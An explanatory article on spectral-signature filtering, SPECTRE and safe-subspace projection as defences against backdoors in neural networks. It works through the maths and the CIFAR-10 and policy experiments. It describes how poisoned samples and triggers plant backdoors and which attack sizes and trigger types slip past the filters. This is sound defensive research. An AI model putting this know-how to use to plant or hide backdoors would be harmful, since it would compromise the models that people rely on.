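# Spectral signatures and safe-subspace sanitisation: defending neural networks against backdoors by projection

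## What is a backdoor, and what does projecting onto a subspace do?

Spectral signatures and safe-subspace sanitisation are two kinds of defence against backdoors in neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the program does well on a collection of examples. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a trained network shows only when the input contains a trigger, which is a change an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the network works as its owner expects, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor.

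Both defences treat data as points in a high-dimensional space, find the few directions in which the points vary most, and split each point into a part along those directions and a part outside them. They differ in who the defender is and which data they use to find the directions, so the directions mean different things in each defence.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The best-known way to plant a backdoor is to alter the training examples. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first attack of this kind was BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to one chosen class, the target label. These altered examples are called poisoned samples. The trained classifier then assigns the target label to any image with the patch on it.

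In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tested backdoors on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training pictures in each. They took photographs of planes, turned one pixel near the bottom right grey, and labelled them "bird". A person would take the pixel for a speck of cloud. Adding 250 of these pictures to the 5,000 real birds did not reliably create a backdoor. When they added 500, the network classified about nine in ten or more of the planes with the grey pixel as birds. Networks with backdoors of this kind classified unaltered test pictures with 92–93% accuracy, the same as a network trained on clean data.

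The poisoned share, written ε, is the fraction of samples that the attacker has altered. Its value depends on whether it is measured against the whole dataset or a single class. Five hundred pictures amount to a tenth of the real birds but only about 1% of the whole collection. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) therefore uses a separate symbol for each share. Either share can be tiny. In a face-recognition attack described in the paper, where the trigger was a pair of black-framed glasses, about one poisoned sample in ten thousand was enough for the backdoor to work more than 90% of the time.

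Attackers who cannot change the labels can use a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned samples keep their correct labels. This typically takes more poisoned samples, but NIST considers it a more realistic threat. Not all poisoning creates a backdoor. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes backdoors from indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers accuracy overall, and from targeted poisoning, which causes errors on particular unaltered inputs. Of the three, only a backdoor needs a trigger, so the attacker must both poison the training data and add the trigger to the input at the time of use.

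Networks that choose actions can have backdoors, just as classifiers can. A policy is a function, often a neural network, that maps an agent's observation of its surroundings (the state) to an action. The policy's return is the reward the agent collects over time. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) imagine a driving policy downloaded from an untrusted source. The car drives normally until the attacker puts a special sticker in view of its camera, which triggers a harmful action such as crashing. The sticker changes only the observation. If s is the true state and f is the vector that the trigger adds to it, the policy picks its action for s + f while the car is still at s. The damage may also come later, because an action that earns a good reward now can lead the agent into a situation from which it cannot recover.

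### Splitting a vector in two

An image enters a network as a list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into another list, called activations. The activations that a layer produces for an input are that input's representation at that layer. Any such list is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In practice these vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions (the observations in one of Bharti and colleagues' Atari games have 28,224), but two are enough to show the method.

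For example, the four clean data points (5, 4), (−1, −2), (3, 0) and (1, 2) have mean (2, 1). Subtracting this mean from each point, which is called centring, gives (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

The covariance matrix records how the coordinates vary together. Each diagonal entry is the average square of one centred coordinate, which is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5 for both coordinates. Each off-diagonal entry is the average product of the two centred coordinates, which is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4.

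An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so that direction has eigenvalue 1. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its eigenvectors, so the four points spread widely along the rising diagonal and only a little across it.

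Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the same directions without forming the covariance matrix. If the centred points are the rows of a matrix X, SVD factors X into three matrices. One contains the directions, and another contains the singular values, which measure the spread along each direction. Here the singular values are 6 and 2. Squaring them and dividing by the number of points recovers the eigenvalues 9 and 1.

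We can split a fifth vector, (5, 1), which is already centred, into a part along the line through (1, 1) and a part perpendicular to it. The unit vector on that line is u = (1, 1)/√2. The inner product of (5, 1) with u is 6/√2, or about 4.24, and multiplying u by this number gives (3, 3), the orthogonal projection of (5, 1) onto the line. Subtracting the projection from (5, 1) leaves the perpendicular part, (2, −2), whose length, about 2.83, is the residual.

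(5, 1) = (3, 3) + (2, −2)

In higher dimensions, the projection uses d eigenvectors instead of one. These eigenvectors span a subspace, and the projection onto it is the sum of the projections onto each eigenvector. The directions perpendicular to the subspace make up its complement. The safe subspace, as Bharti and colleagues call it, is spanned by the d directions of greatest variance in clean data.

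Suppose an attacker adds the trigger (2, −2) to a clean observation (3, 3), producing (5, 1). Projecting onto the line removes the trigger and returns exactly (3, 3). But projection can fail in two ways. A trigger of (2, 2) would survive because it lies along the line. Projection can also damage clean data: the clean point (1, −1) would move to (0, 0) and lose everything that set it apart from the mean.

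### Two defenders

The first kind of defender, here called the trainer, trains the network herself on data from outside. In Tran and colleagues' setting, the attacker may know her network's architecture and training algorithm, but can only tamper with the data. The trainer therefore has the whole training set, including the poisoned samples, and can retrain the network. She does not know which samples are poisoned or which class is the target label.

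She can, however, train a first network on all the data, run each training sample through it and record its representation at a late layer. Within each class, she can compute the mean and the leading direction by SVD and use them to score how far each sample stands out (the spectral signature method). She wants to end up with a training set free of poisoned samples, so that a second network trained on it has no backdoor. She uses representations because, when Tran and colleagues tried the same calculation on the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect.

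The other defender, the downloader, has a finished network that he cannot retrain and no access to its training data. NIST notes that organisations increasingly rely on pre-trained models and that their exposure grows accordingly. The downloader can still collect some data that he trusts. In the driving example, he can test the car for a few days in an enclosed facility where nobody can put up stickers. Safe-subspace sanitisation consists of using these observations to compute a covariance matrix, its leading eigenvectors and a projection, then applying that projection to every later observation before it reaches the network.

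The downloader leaves the backdoor in the weights and aims only to keep triggers from reaching it. He treats all inputs the same way, so he does not have to decide whether a given input carries a trigger. Guo and colleagues call this kind of defence preemptive, and warn that it must not degrade the inputs so far that accuracy suffers. The original method projects the observations that enter the policy and leaves the hidden activations unchanged, so the downloader does not need to look inside the network.

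Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: the possibly poisoned training data, a separate clean dataset, control over training, and access to the model's parameters. The trainer has all of these except perhaps the clean dataset. For the downloader, the clean dataset alone can be enough.

### Why the source of the directions matters

The trainer computes her directions from a mixture of clean and poisoned samples, and the downloader computes his from clean data only. Tran and colleagues derive what mixing does to a covariance matrix. Write C for the covariance of the clean samples, W for that of the poisoned ones, and Δ for the difference between their two means. The covariance of the mixture is then

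(1 − ε)C + εW + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term adds variance only along Δ, the line that joins the clean mean to the poisoned mean.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose C has 5 on the diagonal and 4 off it, one sample in ten is poisoned, and all the poisoned samples are at the same point, so that W is zero and Δ = (7, −7). The variance is now 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 along (1, 1) and 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 98 = 9.72 along (1, −1). The leading direction therefore changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1), the direction that separates the poisoned samples from the clean ones.

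The trainer can use the new leading direction to detect the poisoned samples. Along it, they lie about 8.9 from the mean of the mixture, while all four clean points lie within 2.4 of it. If she had used the leading direction of the clean data, (1, 1), the poisoned samples would have looked average because they have no offset along that direction.

The same swing would defeat the downloader's defence. If his trusted sample contained poisoned data in this proportion and he kept only one direction, he would keep (1, −1). The projection would then leave the trigger unchanged and remove most of the ordinary variation. Because the trainer treats large variance as suspicious while the downloader trusts it, a method that is sound for one can be harmful for the other.

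The trainer can detect the poison from the leading direction only if Δ is large enough. With Δ = (3, −3), the variance along (1, −1) is only 2.52, so the leading direction stays close to that of the clean data and does not expose the poison.

The downloader's weak point is his supply of clean data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) survey 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and call a trusted clean sample a standard assumption in the literature. They consider it unrealistic to require clean *training* data for models that circulate on public repositories, and would prefer defences to use fresh samples from the same distribution. A test drive provides roughly such samples, as long as the test track resembles the roads where the car will later drive.

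### Two numbers, always together

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor takes effect. For a classifier, Guo and colleagues compute it by adding the trigger to test images from every class except the target class and counting how many the network assigns to the target label. Excluding the target class makes sense because, if the target label is "bird", classifying an image of a bird with the trigger as "bird" doesn't show that the backdoor worked. Clean performance is accuracy on inputs without a trigger or, for a policy, the return in an environment without one. For policies, Bharti and colleagues compare the return with and without the trigger instead of reporting a success rate.

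The right target for the attack success rate is often a little above zero, because even a clean network, trained without poisoned data, misclassifies some triggered images as the target label. In one of Tran and colleagues' attacks, with cat as the target label, the defended network classified 8.3% of triggered images as cats, compared with 8.0% for a clean network.

A defence has to be judged on both attack success rate and clean accuracy, because either one alone is easy to satisfy. Replacing every input with a blank image would stop any trigger from working, but it would also make the network useless. Doing nothing would leave clean accuracy unchanged. Guo and colleagues therefore define a "harmless removal" as one that brings the attack success rate close to zero while accuracy stays about the same. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also calls for measuring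 how much a defence changes clean performance, and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) applies the same two measures to language models.

Among the papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed, about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported an attack success rate, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. In their own experiments with five attacks, several defences, including spectral signatures, often preserved accuracy without reducing the attack success rate. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes, every defence but one either left the backdoor working or reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

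Abad and colleagues also want defenders to report what happens when there is no backdoor, which most papers do not discuss. This matters to the downloader because he projects every input whether or not the policy has a backdoor. If it has none, the defence cannot help him and may reduce the policy's clean performance.

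## How do spectral signatures pick out poisoned training samples?

In the method Tran and colleagues proposed in 2018, the trainer gives every training sample an outlier score, removes the highest-scoring samples and retrains the network. The method relies on the spectral signature, which is the extra variance that poisoned samples add to the representations of the class where the attacker hid them.

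### The algorithm

The trainer supplies the training set and a value for ε, her upper estimate of how much poison one class could contain. She then takes these steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poisoned samples.
2. Pick a late layer. For each class, run every sample with that label through the network and record its representation at that layer.
3. Compute the mean representation of the class and subtract it from each representation.
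4. Make the centred representations the rows of a matrix and find its top singular vector v, the direction in which the class varies most.
5. Take the inner product of each centred representation with v and square it. This is the sample's outlier score.
6. Remove the highest-scoring samples from the class, 1.5 times as many as ε allows for.
7. When every class has gone through steps 3 to 6, train a new network on the remaining samples, starting from fresh random weights.

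The defender works class by class because the differences between birds, cats and trucks would otherwise account for the largest variance. She squares each sample's inner product with v because SVD determines v only up to its sign, so the inner products for poisoned samples may be strongly positive or strongly negative. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, with Δ = (7, −7), each poisoned sample scores about 79 and no clean point scores more than 6. The new network needs fresh weights because the old ones already contain the backdoor.

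*SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the same idea to defend federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model without pooling their data. It also scores samples along the top singular vector of their class, but does not square the result.

### Why the trigger stands out in late layers

In the earlier example of a plane with one grey pixel and the label "bird", everything in the picture except the pixel points to "plane". To fit the label, training must adjust the weights until the pixel outweighs the rest of the picture. The last layer of a classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the entries in the representation, so the pixel has to shift the representation a long way in a direction that raises the score for "bird". All the poisoned planes share the pixel, so their representations shift in roughly the same direction. Tran and colleagues offer a shorter version of this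 argument as intuition and do not prove that training must behave this way.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, provide some evidence that networks learn the trigger as a strong feature. They put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, changed the labels of those pictures to one target class, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the poisoned dataset. The more poisoned pictures a half contained, the more strongly the networks trained on it favoured the target label on other pictures with the square. Their output on clean pictures did not change. Because the experiment measured only outputs, it does not show where in the representation the feature ends up.

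For that, Tran and colleagues plotted 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned pictures from one class in several ways. The two groups separated clearly only when they used the learned representations and projected them onto the top singular vector. The alternatives fail for different reasons:

- **Raw pixels.** The trigger changes one pixel out of 1,024, while ordinary photographs of birds differ in nearly all of them. The top singular vector of the raw pictures therefore follows ordinary differences between photographs.
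- **Vector norms.** The norm, or length, of a representation combines its size in every direction. Poisoned samples had somewhat different norms from clean ones, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.
- **Random directions.** A random direction in a space with d dimensions typically picks up only 1/√d of the length of Δ. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, used CIFAR-10 representations with 4,096 entries, for which that fraction is 1/64.

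### How far apart the two groups must be

Tran and colleagues also prove a lemma that gives a sufficient condition for the method to work. Let C and W be the covariances of the clean and the poisoned representations in a class, and suppose that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. As before, Δ is the difference between the two means and ε is the poisoned share, here measured within the class. The lemma states that if

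‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some threshold t separates the groups along v. Fewer than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie farther than t from the mean of the mixture, and fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples lie nearer than t.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that v points roughly along Δ. As the previous section showed, mixing the groups adds the term ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance. This term has rank one (it acts along a single direction), and it adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v must be at least that large. Now let a be the distance between the two means measured along v. The spread within the two groups contributes at most σ² to the variance along v, and the rank-one term contributes ε(1 − ε)a². Putting the two bounds together gives

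a² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε))

so if Δ is long, a must be nearly as long.

The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which at most σ²/r² of any group lies farther than r from the group's own mean. Choosing r = σ/√ε makes that fraction ε. Along v, the mean of the mixture lies εa from the clean mean and (1 − ε)a from the poisoned mean. A suitable threshold therefore exists if εa + σ/√ε is smaller than (1 − ε)a − σ/√ε, or equivalently if

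(1 − 2ε)a > 2σ/√ε

If ε = 5%, the lemma requires ‖Δ‖² ≥ 120σ², so the means must be at least about 11 standard deviations apart. At that minimum distance, a is at least 9.95σ. All but 5% of the clean samples then lie within 4.97σ of the mixture's mean, and all but 5% of the poisoned samples lie beyond 4.98σ, which leaves just enough room for a threshold between them.

Tran and colleagues leave out the factor (1 − 2ε) in their written proof. With the factor restored, the argument seems to support the lemma's constant of 6 only up to a poisoned share of about 5%, although they state the lemma for any share below one half. By the same reasoning, a share of 10% needs a constant of about 7.4, and a share of 20% needs about 12.4.

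The lemma itself fails when the poisoned share, ε, is large. Suppose ε = 40%, the data have one dimension, and half of each group lies σ above its mean and half lies σ below. With ‖Δ‖² = 15σ², as the lemma requires, half the clean samples lie 2.5σ from the mixture's mean while half the poisoned ones lie only 1.3σ from it, so no threshold on this distance separates the two groups. This matters little in practice, since an attacker rarely controls so much of a class. Tran and colleagues also say that they did not try to optimise the constants.

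The required distance of 11 standard deviations is large. When two bell-shaped groups are four standard deviations apart, only about 2% of each group lies past the midpoint. The lemma requires more partly because Chebyshev's inequality has to cover groups of any shape, and partly because the trainer does not know in advance which direction separates the groups. The poisoned samples must add enough variance to pull v towards themselves, and the fewer there are, the farther away they must be. At a poisoned share of 1%, the required distance rises to about 24 standard deviations.

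The lemma also assumes that the means and covariances are known exactly. Tran and colleagues prove a version for finite samples, with a constant of 10, that requires the number of samples n to be on the order of d log n/ε. With d = 4,096 entries, as Hayase and colleagues used, n = 5,000 pictures in a class and ε = 5%, that expression is about 700,000, far more than the 5,000 pictures available. The theory therefore explains why the method can work but does not guarantee that it will work on a dataset like CIFAR-10.

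### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested the method mainly on a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. They chose eight pairs of classes, four by hand and four at random. For each pair they took pictures from the first class, added a small mark (a single pixel, an X or an L) and labelled them as the second class. Each attack used either 250 or 500 poisoned pictures, equal to 5% or 10% of the 5,000 clean pictures in the target class.

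The poison left a trace in the singular values. For the bird class, adding the poisoned planes raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613 and the second from 1,116 to 1,207. For the cat class, adding poisoned cars raised the largest from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second only from 892 to 1,031. (The row for clean cats is labelled "Cats + cars", apparently a misprint.) The added variance was thus concentrated in one direction, as expected from the rank-one term.

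These figures also allow a rough check on the lemma. The poisoned planes moved the mean of the bird class by 6.19. If there were 500 of them among 5,500 pictures, the mean moved by one eleventh of Δ, so Δ had a length of about 68. The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 along their widest direction. The clean and poisoned means were therefore about 4 standard deviations apart, and the same calculation for cats gives 5.6. The lemma requires about 8 when one eleventh of the samples are poisoned, so its guarantee did not apply to these experiments, although the filter still worked.

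They filtered at the second-to-last residual unit, a block of layers near the end of the network, because filtering there removed the most poisoned pictures on average. A real trainer could not choose a layer this way, since she does not know which pictures are poisoned. The choice may not matter much, as the method also removed the backdoor at many other late layers.

The table shows four of the 18 backdoors tested, each with 250 and with 500 poisoned pictures. The last column shows how often a network trained on clean data assigns the target label to the same triggered pictures.

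| Target label | Poisoned pictures added | Attack success before | Poisoned pictures left | Attack success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
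| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The filter removed every poisoned picture in 20 of the 36 runs and left more than ten in only three. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above the clean network's, and clean accuracy was between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for the clean network.

The filter did worst in the first row, where it missed 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures. The backdoor disappeared anyway, probably because 57 pictures were too few to plant it again. Hayase and colleagues found that a one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 stops working when the number of poisoned pictures falls to around 64. The filter missed the most in the rows where the attack had worked least well before filtering. This fits the explanation above, since a network that has only half learned the trigger has not moved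 the poisoned pictures very far.

A second network design, VGG, gave similar results with 500 poisoned pictures. In the worst of its 18 runs, 23 of the 500 escaped the filter. With 250 poisoned pictures, the attack often failed to create a backdoor in the first place.

Tran and colleagues then tried a harder case. The method needs poisoned samples to differ from clean ones by much more than clean ones differ from each other, so they merged cats and dogs into a single class called "pets". They planted backdoors in both directions, labelling marked cars as pets and marked pets as cars. Over 16 runs the filter left at most six poisoned pictures, and after retraining the attack success rate was 0.3% or less. One conference reviewer was not fully convinced and still wanted tests on classes with sharply distinct subgroups, on unusual clean samples, and on attackers who know about the defence. Merging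 cats and dogs is only a mild test of distinct subgroups, since a CIFAR-10 network already has to represent both as furry animals with four legs.

### What the removal rule costs

The trainer does not know the target label, so she has to remove samples from every class. If the attacker has added 250 poisoned pictures to one class and she sets ε correctly, she removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these are poisoned, so she discards at least 3,500 clean pictures, 7% of the original 50,000. With 500 poisoned pictures she discards at least 7,000, or 14%. If she knew the target label and the filter caught all the poison, she would discard 125 clean pictures in the first case and 250 in the second.

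On CIFAR-10 this loss hardly affected accuracy. It could be more harmful elsewhere, because the highest-scoring samples in a clean class are those furthest from the class average along its main direction of variation. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features a network needs to generalise appear in only a few training examples. A filter that removes unusual samples from every class may remove some of those examples.

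The factor of 1.5 is a practical compromise that Tran and colleagues do not derive. Under the lemma's definition of separation, nearly as many clean samples as poisoned ones could lie beyond the threshold, so the trainer would have to remove almost 2ε of the class to be certain of removing them all. Hayase and colleagues kept the factor of 1.5 in their defence.

The rule also requires the trainer to guess how many samples are poisoned. If she allows for 250 poisoned pictures when there are 500, she removes 375 from the target class and leaves at least 125 poisoned ones behind. If she guesses too high, she loses more clean data, and the rule removes the same number of samples even when none are poisoned. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), a spectral filter flagged about a tenth of the samples in a training set that contained no poison.

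### Later tests

The 2018 experiments used small pictures, small marks and attackers who did not try to avoid detection. Later tests have been less favourable, even when the attack was not designed to evade the defence. Khaddaj, Mądry and colleagues reimplemented the method and tested it on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. They measured how often the retrained network gave triggered pictures their *true* label, so a high figure means the defence worked. In three of the four attacks with changed labels, the figure rose only from 20% to 31%, from 13% to 14%, and from 11% to 13%. In the fourth it rose from 50% to 78%. The filter did better against the four clean-label attacks, where the figure reached between 72% and 86%. Some of the eight attacks were much larger than those of 2018, poisoning up to 5% of the whole training set, or about 2,500 pictures.

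*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on models that write short descriptions of code. The poisoned examples taught the model to give one fixed, false description whenever the code contained a trigger. Researchers in this field usually score samples along ten singular vectors instead of one and keep the 1.5ε rule. With 1% of the data poisoned, these settings stopped all three types of trigger. With 10% poisoned, two of the three types still worked every time.

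They count the usual setting as suboptimal in six of the nine attack scenarios, although the attack success rates in their table differ in only five. In one case, a different setting cut the attack success rate from 100% to 4%. They found that setting by trying 28 combinations and checking which one worked, which a trainer who does not know the attack cannot do. No single setting worked everywhere. They also argue that defenders are unlikely to know what share of the data is poisoned, and suggest removing a fixed percentage instead. Removing 15% worked better on average than removing 10%, but the average attack success rate was still 67%.

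Le and colleagues also looked at how researchers judge a filter without retraining. The usual measure is recall, the share of poisoned samples the filter catches. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, recall barely correlated with whether the backdoor survived. The share of clean samples in the remaining data was a better predictor, which is consistent with the 57 pictures in the bird class being harmless.

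The filter can also fail when there are only a few poisoned samples, even if there are enough to implant a backdoor. When Hayase and colleagues varied the number of poisoned pictures in a one-pixel attack, the filter removed the backdoor completely when there were 512 or more. It failed with 64 to 256, because the direction of greatest variance no longer separated the poisoned pictures from the clean ones.

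## What if the poison does not lie along the leading direction?

The spectral signature filter scores samples along the single direction in which a class varies most. If the clean samples vary widely, that direction may have nothing to do with the poison.

Suppose the clean samples of a class have a variance of 100 along a horizontal axis and 1 along a vertical axis. The attacker's samples make up 5% of the class, have the same spread, and lie 8 units higher, which is eight vertical standard deviations. By the formula for mixtures, the poison raises the vertical variance only from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 64, or about 4, while the horizontal variance stays at 100. The top singular vector is therefore horizontal, and the poisoned samples have the same distribution along it as the clean ones. If the trainer removed the 7.5% of samples with the highest scores, she would catch only about 7.5% of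 the poison.

Whitening solves this problem by rescaling the data so that the clean part has the same variance in every direction. Here it means dividing the horizontal coordinates by 10 and leaving the vertical ones unchanged. The horizontal variance falls to 1, the vertical variance is still about 4, and the top singular vector now points towards the poison. When the wide and narrow directions are not parallel to the axes, multiplying each centred sample by C^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the clean covariance, has the same effect.

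But the trainer does not know the clean covariance. If she whitens with the covariance of the mixture, she divides the vertical coordinates by about 2, both variances become 1, and no direction stands out. She has to estimate the clean covariance from data that contain the poison.

### How SPECTRE works

SPECTRE, the defence that Hayase and colleagues proposed in 2021, combines whitening with such an estimate. It has six steps:

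1. Train a network on all the data, record the representations at a late layer and identify the target class.
2. Centre the representations of that class and project them onto their top k singular vectors.
3. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean samples with a robust estimator, meaning one that a small share of false samples cannot shift very far.
4. Whiten all the samples in the class with these estimates.
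5. Give each sample a quantum entropy score (explained below) and remove the highest-scoring ones, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned samples.
6. Train a new network on what remains.

SPECTRE removes samples from only one class, so on CIFAR-10 it discards a tenth as many images as the original filter, which has to be applied to all ten classes.

The robust estimator comes from earlier work in statistics and assumes that clean data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It first pairs the samples and subtracts one from the other in each pair, which cancels the mean. It then computes a covariance and checks whether squares and products of the coordinates vary more than they would in a Gaussian with that covariance. If they do, it drops the samples responsible and repeats the calculation. A similar procedure then estimates the mean.

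The opening example shows why this can work. The poisoned samples lie about 3.8 of the mixture's standard deviations above its mean. In a Gaussian distribution, only about one sample in 7,000 would lie that far out in either direction, but here about one in twenty lies near that distance because of the poison.

Step 2 projects onto fewer dimensions because estimating a covariance takes a lot of data. In d dimensions, the estimator's guarantee requires on the order of d²/ε² samples. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 5%, that is nearly 7 billion, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. Projecting onto 20 dimensions reduces the requirement to 160,000, which is still far more than a class contains, so the evidence that SPECTRE works on CIFAR-10 comes from experiments rather than the guarantee.

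### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, the trainer could score a sample by its squared length, which counts all k directions equally, or by its squared inner product with the top singular vector, which uses only that direction. The quantum entropy score includes both options and everything between them. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) introduced it as a general method for finding outliers. The name refers to an entropy term in the optimisation problem whose solution gives the score's weights.

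Write h for a whitened sample, Σ for the covariance of all the whitened samples, clean and poisoned, and ‖Σ‖ for its largest eigenvalue. The score is

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

Here I is the identity matrix and exp is the matrix exponential. The formula gives each eigenvector of Σ a weight that depends on its eigenvalue, and dividing by Tr(Q), the sum of Q's diagonal entries, makes the weights add up to 1. Before this division, a direction in which the variance is still 1, as it should be for clean data, has weight 1, and the direction of greatest variance has weight e^α.

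When α = 0, all directions have equal weight and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α approaches infinity, the top direction's share of the weight approaches 100% and the score approaches the squared inner product with that direction. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, for which e^α is about 55. If k = 50 and the poison has raised the variance in only one direction, that direction has about half of the weight, compared with 2% when α = 0.

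They compared five values of α on attacks of varying strength. An m-way pixel attack divides the poisoned pictures into m groups and marks each group with a different pixel, which spreads the poison over several directions. To use the backdoor, the attacker puts all m pixels on one picture. The table shows how many poisoned pictures the filter missed.

| Attack | Poisoned pictures | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | α = ∞ |
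|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-way | 500 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| 2-way | 250 | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 3-way | 62 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With 62 poisoned pictures, only one direction stood out after whitening, and the squared length mixed it with dozens of uninformative ones. With 500, the poisoned pictures varied widely in many directions. This pulled the top singular vector about 36 degrees away from the line between the two means, so scoring along that vector alone missed 118 pictures, while the squared length missed three. The trainer does not know which case she faces, so an intermediate α is the safer choice. The exact value seems to matter less. In the full results, the 2-way attack left 13 pictures at α = 4 instead of 30, so small differences between neighbouring columns may not mean much.

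### Where SPECTRE succeeds and the plain filter fails

The spectral signature filter of Tran and colleagues could not stop the one-pixel attack at the end of the previous section when there were few poisoned pictures. Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE on the same attack, which made the network classify trucks as deer. They gave the spectral signature filter the target class, so both defences removed the same number of pictures.

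| Poisoned pictures | Attack success, no defence | Plain filter: poison removed | Attack success after | SPECTRE: poison removed | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.0% |

With 62 to 250 poisoned pictures, the plain filter left a working backdoor and SPECTRE removed it. With 62 and 125, the plain filter seems to have made the backdoor more effective, because it removed only clean deer pictures and so raised the poisoned share of the class. But each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain part of this effect.

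The plain filter also failed against larger attacks with less noticeable marks. When the trigger was a faint periodic pattern over the whole picture, the filter caught 19 of 500 poisoned pictures and SPECTRE caught 493. Against clean-label attacks, SPECTRE found every poisoned picture in all cases where the attack succeeded more than 10% of the time.

Hayase and colleagues removed steps from the defence to find out which ones mattered. In the one-pixel attack with 125 poisoned pictures, quantum entropy scores caught none of them without whitening, 51 after whitening with the ordinary covariance of the mixture, and 124 after whitening with the robust estimate. Ordinary whitening probably still helped because a poisoned sample can remain unusually far from the mean even when all the variances are equal.

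Hayase and colleagues state in their abstract that SPECTRE completely removes the backdoor whenever the benchmark attacks succeed, but their appendix reports exceptions. They repeated the pixel attacks on nine other pairs of classes, and SPECTRE stopped all the one-pixel attacks or came close. Against 3-way attacks with 125 poisoned pictures, it caught fewer than half of the poisoned pictures for five of the nine pairs. When pictures of dogs were labelled as cats, it caught only one, and the attack still succeeded 67% of the time. With 500 pictures of planes labelled as trucks, it caught 374, and the attack still succeeded 58% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges clean and poisoned pictures before the layer the defence examines.

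*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which studies backdoors in small synthetic training sets condensed from larger ones, reports that SPECTRE was also not robust across all the datasets tested.

### How many directions to keep

SPECTRE needs a value for k, the number of directions that the projection in step 2 keeps. If k is too small, the projection discards the poison's direction before whitening can reveal it. In the opening example, k = 1 would keep only the horizontal axis. SPECTRE needs the largest k against weak attacks, because they add little variance and so their direction comes far down the list of singular vectors.

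If k is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. The lower-ranked directions of real representations often have heavy tails, meaning that a few clean samples lie much farther out than they would under a Gaussian distribution. The robust estimator identifies clean data only by assuming they are Gaussian, so these samples distort its estimate.

The trainer would face a second problem if they skipped the projection altogether. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), which is not about backdoors, shows that when the number of dimensions approaches the number of samples, the ordinary covariance matrix becomes nearly singular and whitening greatly amplifies directions that contain only noise. This would be a serious risk with 4,096 dimensions and about 5,000 samples, but it is unlikely to explain failures when k is a few dozen, because there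 are then many samples per dimension.

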